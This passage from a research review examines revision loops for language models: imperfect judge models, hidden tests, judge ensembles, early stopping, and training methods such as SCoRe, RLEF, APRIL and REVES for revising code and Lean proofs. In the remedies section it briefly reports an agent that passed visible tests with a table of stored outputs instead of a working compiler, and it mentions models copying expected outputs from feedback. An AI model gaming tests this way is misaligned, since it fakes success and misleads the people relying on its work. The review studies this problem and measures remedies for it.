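Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, studied revision loops without a reliable check. A model edited drawings written in TikZ, a language for diagrams, following instructions such as removing a shark's teeth. A judge model scored each result and wrote feedback, for up to five attempts. Eight people also rated the drawings, which made it possible to count the judge's mistakes.

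The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted about 95% of the correct drawings, but 29% of the drawings it accepted were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error, was 0.815. A rule that accepted everything scored 0.751 on one set of drawings by the same model, so 0.815 is less impressive than it sounds. When the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B judged its own drawings, about 70% of those it accepted were wrong.

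The effect of feedback depended on how strong the model was. Qwen began with 20 to 24 perfect edits out of 100 and reached 33 to 36 with Gemini's feedback. A placebo that always replied that the edit had not been applied brought it to 28 to 30, so a good part of the gain came from trying again. Gemini began with about 75 perfect edits. The same placebo lowered its score because it prompted changes to drawings that were already correct, and real feedback added only a few perfect edits.

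Gemini improved most, to as many as 85, with a judge that gave a score but no written feedback. The judge compared each drawing with ones that people had already rated perfect, so it could stop the loop at the right moment. Such a judge isn't usable in practice, but the result shows that accurate stopping helped the strong model more than written feedback did. The study didn't compare revision with fresh attempts, which a good judge would also have helped.

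#### Checking parts of an answer

Sometimes a program or a person can check one claim in an answer but not the whole answer. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to use such checks to choose among 16 answers to questions about medical images. Several answers may depend on the same claim, such as the type of scan, so one check can support some answers and count against others. In the ideal case, where 64 answers cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks of single claims identify the right answer, while finding it 95% of the time by checking whole answers takes about 60 checks.

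The method chose correctly just 0.26 to 0.58 points more often than a majority vote on four question sets, and the improvement was statistically clear on only two. Many of the checks came from a model whose verdicts were little better than chance. On one set, the vote failed on 1,333 questions, and for 706 of them none of the 16 answers was correct, so no selection method could have helped. A revision loop could in principle use a failed claim to write a new answer, but Zhang and colleagues kept the answers fixed.

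### Remedies with measured support

The most direct remedy is to keep some tests out of the loop and run them only on the final candidates. In the compiler example, selecting by hidden tests would have favored the real compiler, which scored 43%, over the table of stored outputs, which scored 0%. By the formula, adding a second check that also passes 5% of wrong answers, with errors independent of the first check's, would raise the ceiling at p = 0.05 from 51% to 95%. In practice the same mistake often passes both checks, so the gain is smaller. Hidden tests also lose their value if the loop feeds their results back to the model.

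The evidence for adding better tests to the visible set is mixed. Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined features, as the hidden tests did. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. Richer tests seem to help when the agent could have done the work but had no signal to do it. In bug fixing, Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the hidden tests. Among the patches that then passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke something else in the project.

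Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used eight language models as judges and compared the verdict of a single call with the majority of nine. On MATH-500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and the extra calls changed the success rate by −0.3 to +0.1 points. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, they added 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 with 64. Majority voting raises the ceiling on the success rate only if it increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

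Two forms of early stopping also have support. In Iyengar's simulations, stopping at the first accepted answer saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success, since later samples from the same model are no more likely to be right. Stroebl and colleagues' results suggest that giving up after a few failures avoids the stage when most new acceptances come from hard problems. Giving up makes sense only when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

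All of these choices depend on p and f, which a team can estimate by running the model on a sample of tasks with known answers. Iyengar's method does this with 8 to 64 attempts per task, then chooses the model, the number of attempts and the strictness of the validator. In most settings it came within a point of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The team needs to repeat the estimates when the model changes. Across 19 scoring models, a fixed threshold usually let through more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one, and the difference disappeared after Iyengar reset the threshold for each model. A test suite has no threshold to reset, so a stronger model may need new tests.

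## Training models to revise from feedback

Nearly all the loops described so far used frozen models, many of which had been trained to write programs or proofs but had little training in repairing them. Developers can add that training in two ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts a model's weights to reproduce example answers. *Reinforcement learning* has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

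### Why a model trained to answer once revises badly

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards one answer per problem, so the model is never rewarded for trying a different approach after a failure. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls the resulting models "effective solvers but poor revisers". In nearly 70% of cases where its trained model failed a question five times in a row, the model gave the same wrong answer each time.

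Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *REVES*, prove that two models can be equally accurate on the first attempt but perform very differently in a revision loop. In their proof, a question has N possible answers. One model always gives the same answer, and the other picks at random each time. Both are right on the first attempt with probability 1/N. After K attempts, the first model's chance of having found the right answer is still 1/N, while the second's is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^K. With ten possible answers and eight attempts, these chances are 10% and 57%. But the second model ignores the feedback, so fresh attempts would give it the same advantage. The proof shows that single-answer training can reduce the variety of a model's answers, but it gives no reason to think that revision would beat fresh attempts.

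In their experiments, Qwen2.5-3B solved 5.9% of a set of LiveCodeBench problems on its first attempt and 15.8% within 32 attempts in a revision loop. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its first-attempt score to 9.2% but lowered its score in the loop to 12.0%. Its scores changed in the same way on two other sets of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B did better in the loop after the same training, so this drop is not inevitable.

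### Reinforcement learning for revision in 2024

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini models to correct their answers without outside feedback. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of corrections barely worked. The model learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged, and it corrected the mistakes in the training examples better than new mistakes of its own. SCoRe, their method, therefore trained on the model's own attempts. It first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, then rewarded both, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second, while the accuracy of a model trained only to answer once fell from 61.8% to 59.4%. Gehring,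 Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, added outside feedback. Their Llama 3.1 models had up to three attempts at a competition programming problem and saw the results of the public tests after each failure. The reward also depended on hidden tests, so the model could not get it by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

### APRIL's supply of broken proofs

Supervised training needs many examples of a failed attempt, its diagnostic and a correction, but most public collections of Lean proofs contain only finished proofs. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) generated failed proofs from 39,492 correct ones. They replaced a theorem's name with that of a similar theorem, swapped one tactic for another, or had a language model rewrite either one line or the end of the proof, and kept the versions that Lean rejected. The resulting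 dataset, APRIL, has 260,125 examples, each with the broken proof, Lean's error and goal, the correct proof, and a written explanation.

Each model had one chance to repair each of 1,835 broken proofs based on theorems outside the training set. The table shows the percentage each model repaired.

| Model | Before training | Trained to repair and explain | Trained to repair only |
|---|---|---|---|
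| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 1.1 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion | 11.1 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 15.5 | 34.6 | 36.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 26.8 | not trained | not trained |

A small general model thus matched a specialist prover eight times its size at this one task. But the specialist provers' gains came almost entirely from the artificial errors. After training to repair and explain, the smaller Goedel prover fixed 41.7% of swapped tactics, up from 19.6%, and 36.8% of swapped theorems, up from 12.7%. It fixed 18.5% of errors where a language model had written the faulty line, down from 20.0%, and 20.8% of those where a language model had rewritten the end of the proof, up from 19.4%. These last two kinds of error look most like the mistakes a prover makes in a real loop, but they make up only a sixth of the dataset.

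Wang and colleagues tried to collect real failures by having one prover attempt the theorems and another repair the results. They discarded the method because the second prover usually wrote a new proof from scratch. As a result, APRIL teaches a model to make local edits and contains no cases where the right response is to abandon the proof. The study also did not include search, a second round, or fresh attempts by the trained models. Deng and colleagues later put an APRIL-trained model into a step-by-step search, where generating extra candidates was usually a better use of time than making repairs.

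### Corrections that carry over between theorems

*Compile to Compress* starts from the observation that provers fail in a few recurring ways. Once variable names and other details are masked, three Lean messages account for 52% of the errors that an 8-billion-parameter Kimina prover made on MiniF2F, and five account for 55% on PutnamBench. Two of the most common messages are for unproved goals and unknown names. If proofs with the same message often need similar corrections, practice on one theorem should help with others.

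The training data came from the provers' own attempts. For each problem, the researchers paired one failed proof with one correct proof, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning that leads from the first to the second. The researchers inserted each Lean message into the proof at the line it refers to. In a small test on 477 MiniF2F problems, where each model had two attempts, a model trained with the messages in place solved 284, and one trained with them collected at the end solved 246. Two fresh attempts by the untrained prover solved 277.

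In the next stage, *expert iteration*, the prover worked through training problems, revising its latest failed proof until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. Successful runs became new training examples, so the model trained on corrections of the errors it was currently making. In a sample of 200 examples from each dataset, 93% to 99% of the corrections built on the failed proof.

At test time, the trained prover could start again or revise any earlier failure. One version chose at random, and the other used a *value model*, a copy of the prover trained to predict which starting point is most likely to lead to a proof. The table shows how many of 660 PutnamBench problems the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 solved with each budget.

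| Version | 64 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, fresh attempts | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| Trained on more correct proofs, fresh attempts | 28 | 37 | 44 |
| Trained to revise, random choice | 63 | 80 | 104 |
| Trained to revise, value model | 63 | 82 | 110 |

The second row rules out extra training data as the explanation for the gap, and cost does not explain it either. With 256 attempts, the original model processed about 979 million input and output tokens, and the trained model with random choice processed about 986 million. Only about half of the trained model's tokens were output, compared with 94% of the original's, so the trained model would have cost less at usual prices.

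Training accounts for only part of the improvement. The original model solved 46 problems with 64 attempts when it used the same random mixture of fresh attempts and revisions. Supervised training on the Claude-written corrections raised this to 47, and expert iteration raised it to 63. Of the 31 extra problems, 14 therefore came from allowing revision, 1 from supervised training, and 16 from expert iteration on the model's own errors. On ProofNet, the original model with the random mixture scored 26.4%, higher than the fully trained model's 23.7%.

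There is weaker evidence that errors with the same message can be corrected in the same way. On the hardest MiniF2F problems, the trained Goedel prover's success rate was 0.34% on unsolved goals and only 4% on the common error it fixed most often. Several frequent errors in the training data were almost never fixed. The model's skill did transfer to new theorems, but a message such as "unsolved goals" covers many different mathematical gaps.

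### REVES step by step

Standard multi-turn reinforcement learning rewards a whole chain of attempts together. If a model gives two wrong answers and then a right one, training makes all three more likely. The credit given to wrong answers cancels out on average over many chains, but it makes learning noisy. REVES rewards each correction separately and repeats the following procedure in each pass through the training data.

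1. The current model attempts every training problem and revises up to a total of eight attempts, stopping at the first correct answer.
2. The system discards problems that the model solved immediately and those it never solved.
3. Each wrong answer in the remaining chains becomes a revision exercise. Its prompt contains the problem, the wrong answer and a notice that the answer is incorrect.
4. The answers in those chains also become checking exercises, which ask the model whether a given answer is right.
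5. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model on the original problems and both kinds of exercise, with one answer and one reward each time.
6. The updated model produces the next set of exercises.

The approach rests on a rewriting of the earlier formula for a revision chain. For a first attempt and two revisions with success rates p, q1 and q2, it becomes

P(the chain succeeds) = p + (1 − p) × q1 + (1 − p)(1 − q1) × q2

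If a model's success rates on three successive prompts are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, its overall chance of success is 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.068, or 38.8%. Each term is the chance of reaching a prompt multiplied by the chance of answering it correctly. Raising the success rate on any revision prompt therefore raises the total, as long as training does not also make the model reach harder prompts more often.

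On LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, with up to 32 attempts and feedback from the public tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 29.5% after REVES, compared with 23.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 25.5% after standard multi-turn training. The three versions solved between 18.0% and 19.4% on the first attempt, so nearly all the difference arose during revision. The 4.0-point lead over multi-turn training fell to 2.5 points on newer LiveCodeBench problems and 1.4 points with Qwen3-4B. Training with REVES was also faster, taking about 30 hours on eight GPUs compared with more than 48 for the multi-turn method.

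The checking exercises did not help by themselves. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Liu and colleagues allowed up to four attempts and stopped at the first correct one. The model scored 13.4% with ordinary training, 10.3% with checking exercises alone, 16.5% with revision exercises alone, and 21.2% with both.

REVES training exercises included no error messages. Even for programming, the model learned only that its previous answer was incorrect, although the loop later supplied failing tests. The gains may come mostly from learning to change a rejected answer, and training on real diagnostics might add more. Gehring and colleagues found that withholding test results during training made their models significantly worse. *ExecCritic* (2026) found that training a bug-fixing agent with feedback from the true tests improved its repairs even when the agent later had only model-written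 tests.

### The reward and the number of rounds

Rewarding only the final answer can weaken the first one, since a model can earn the same reward by correcting its mistakes later. *MusaCoder* (2026), a system that writes GPU programs, therefore bases most of its reward on the first attempt and uses later rounds as extra guidance. Results from RLEF suggest that small models are prone to this problem. After training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score with three fresh attempts fell from 11.8% to 9.7%, although the 70-billion-parameter model's score rose.

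Training on long chains seems less important than training on good corrections. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction. RLEF trained with three attempts per problem, but for a fixed number of programs, its models did best with five attempts per chain, and ten gave no further benefit. OProver's larger model also kept improving well beyond the number of rounds it had trained on. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trained a model to improve harnesses, the programs that run other models. Training it on successive revisions did not consistently beat training it on single revisions.

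### Whether training changes the equal-cost verdict

Training that improves a model's revisions may also improve its fresh attempts. A fair test therefore compares revision with fresh attempts from the same trained model, using the same budget. RLEF comes closest to this test. The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems solved when the model writes three programs and submits one.

| Model | Fresh, before training | Revision, before | Fresh, after training | Revision, after |
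|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, revision did slightly worse than fresh attempts with the smaller model and slightly better with the larger one. After training, it was clearly ahead with the smaller model and led by almost ten points with the larger one. These runs used a temperature of 0.2, which puts fresh attempts at a disadvantage, but revision also did better after training at temperature 1.0 and with larger budgets. The trained models were using the diagnostics, since they made far fewer successful repairs when the test results were replaced with those of a program for an unrelated problem.

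The budget counted programs rather than tokens, and a revision prompt is longer than a fresh one. With at most two revisions per chain, the extra tokens probably don't erase a ten-point lead, but Gehring and colleagues did not measure this. The lead was also smaller on problems unlike those used in training. On HumanEval+, the larger model's revisions were 1.8 points ahead of fresh attempts both before and after training.

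The same check is much less favourable to REVES than its headline gains are. Liu and colleagues tested all their versions of Qwen2.5-7B on LiveCodeBench, with revision and with fresh attempts.

| Training | Solved by revision (%) | Solved by fresh attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.0 | 27.8 |
| Standard multi-turn | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| Multi-turn with self-checking | 25.7 | 30.4 |
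| REVES | 29.5 | 29.3 |

Revision scored almost five points below fresh attempts with the ordinary model and 0.2 points above them with REVES, which is close to a tie. Revising with REVES gained 6.5 points over revising with the ordinary model, but the useful gain is 1.7 points because the ordinary model could already solve 27.8% with fresh attempts. Fresh attempts by a different model had the best score in the table, though a tree search that mixed both methods reached 31.0% with REVES. The paper does not state how many fresh attempts each problem had and does not match tokens, so even the tie is uncertain.

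*Compile to Compress* reports fresh attempts by its trained model only on MiniF2F, broken down by difficulty. Summed across difficulty levels, Goedel solved 204 of 244 problems with fresh attempts, 197 with revision alone, 206 with the random mixture and 212 with the value model, using 64 attempts in each case. The smaller Kimina prover solved 198 with revision alone and 192 with fresh attempts. The paper does not report fresh attempts by the fully trained model on PutnamBench, where the gains were largest, so part of the rise from 41 to 104 could come from better first proofs.

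SCoRe compared revisions with fresh solutions, though without a validator. With 32 solutions per problem and a majority vote, fresh solutions alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 fresh solutions with one correction each raised it by 10.5. The budget again excluded the longer correction prompts. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared revision chains with the same number of independent answers on grade-school mathematics. The feedback was only a notice that the answer was wrong, and training on it brought little benefit. None of these studies compared one trained model's revisions with its fresh attempts at an equal number of tokens.

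### Training as a source of disagreement

Despite that gap, training probably explains some of the conflict between earlier results. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse with revision than with fresh attempts before RLEF and better afterwards, on the same problems with the same feedback. Two studies that used this model at different stages of training would have reached opposite conclusions. Training may also explain why the frozen provers in Li and Li's experiments mostly did worse when shown their failed proofs, while OProver did best with long chains on most benchmarks.

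A frozen model may already have been trained to revise. Goedel-Prover-V2 had learned to correct its proofs during earlier training, which may be why it gained 14 PutnamBench problems from revision before any further training. Commercial models may have had similar practice, which could account for some of the large gains that Claude models made from feedback, but their developers rarely publish enough about training to check. Model size is a poor substitute for this information, because RLEF made an 8-billion-parameter model better at revision than at fresh attempts, while much larger models trained for single answers may still repeat themselves.
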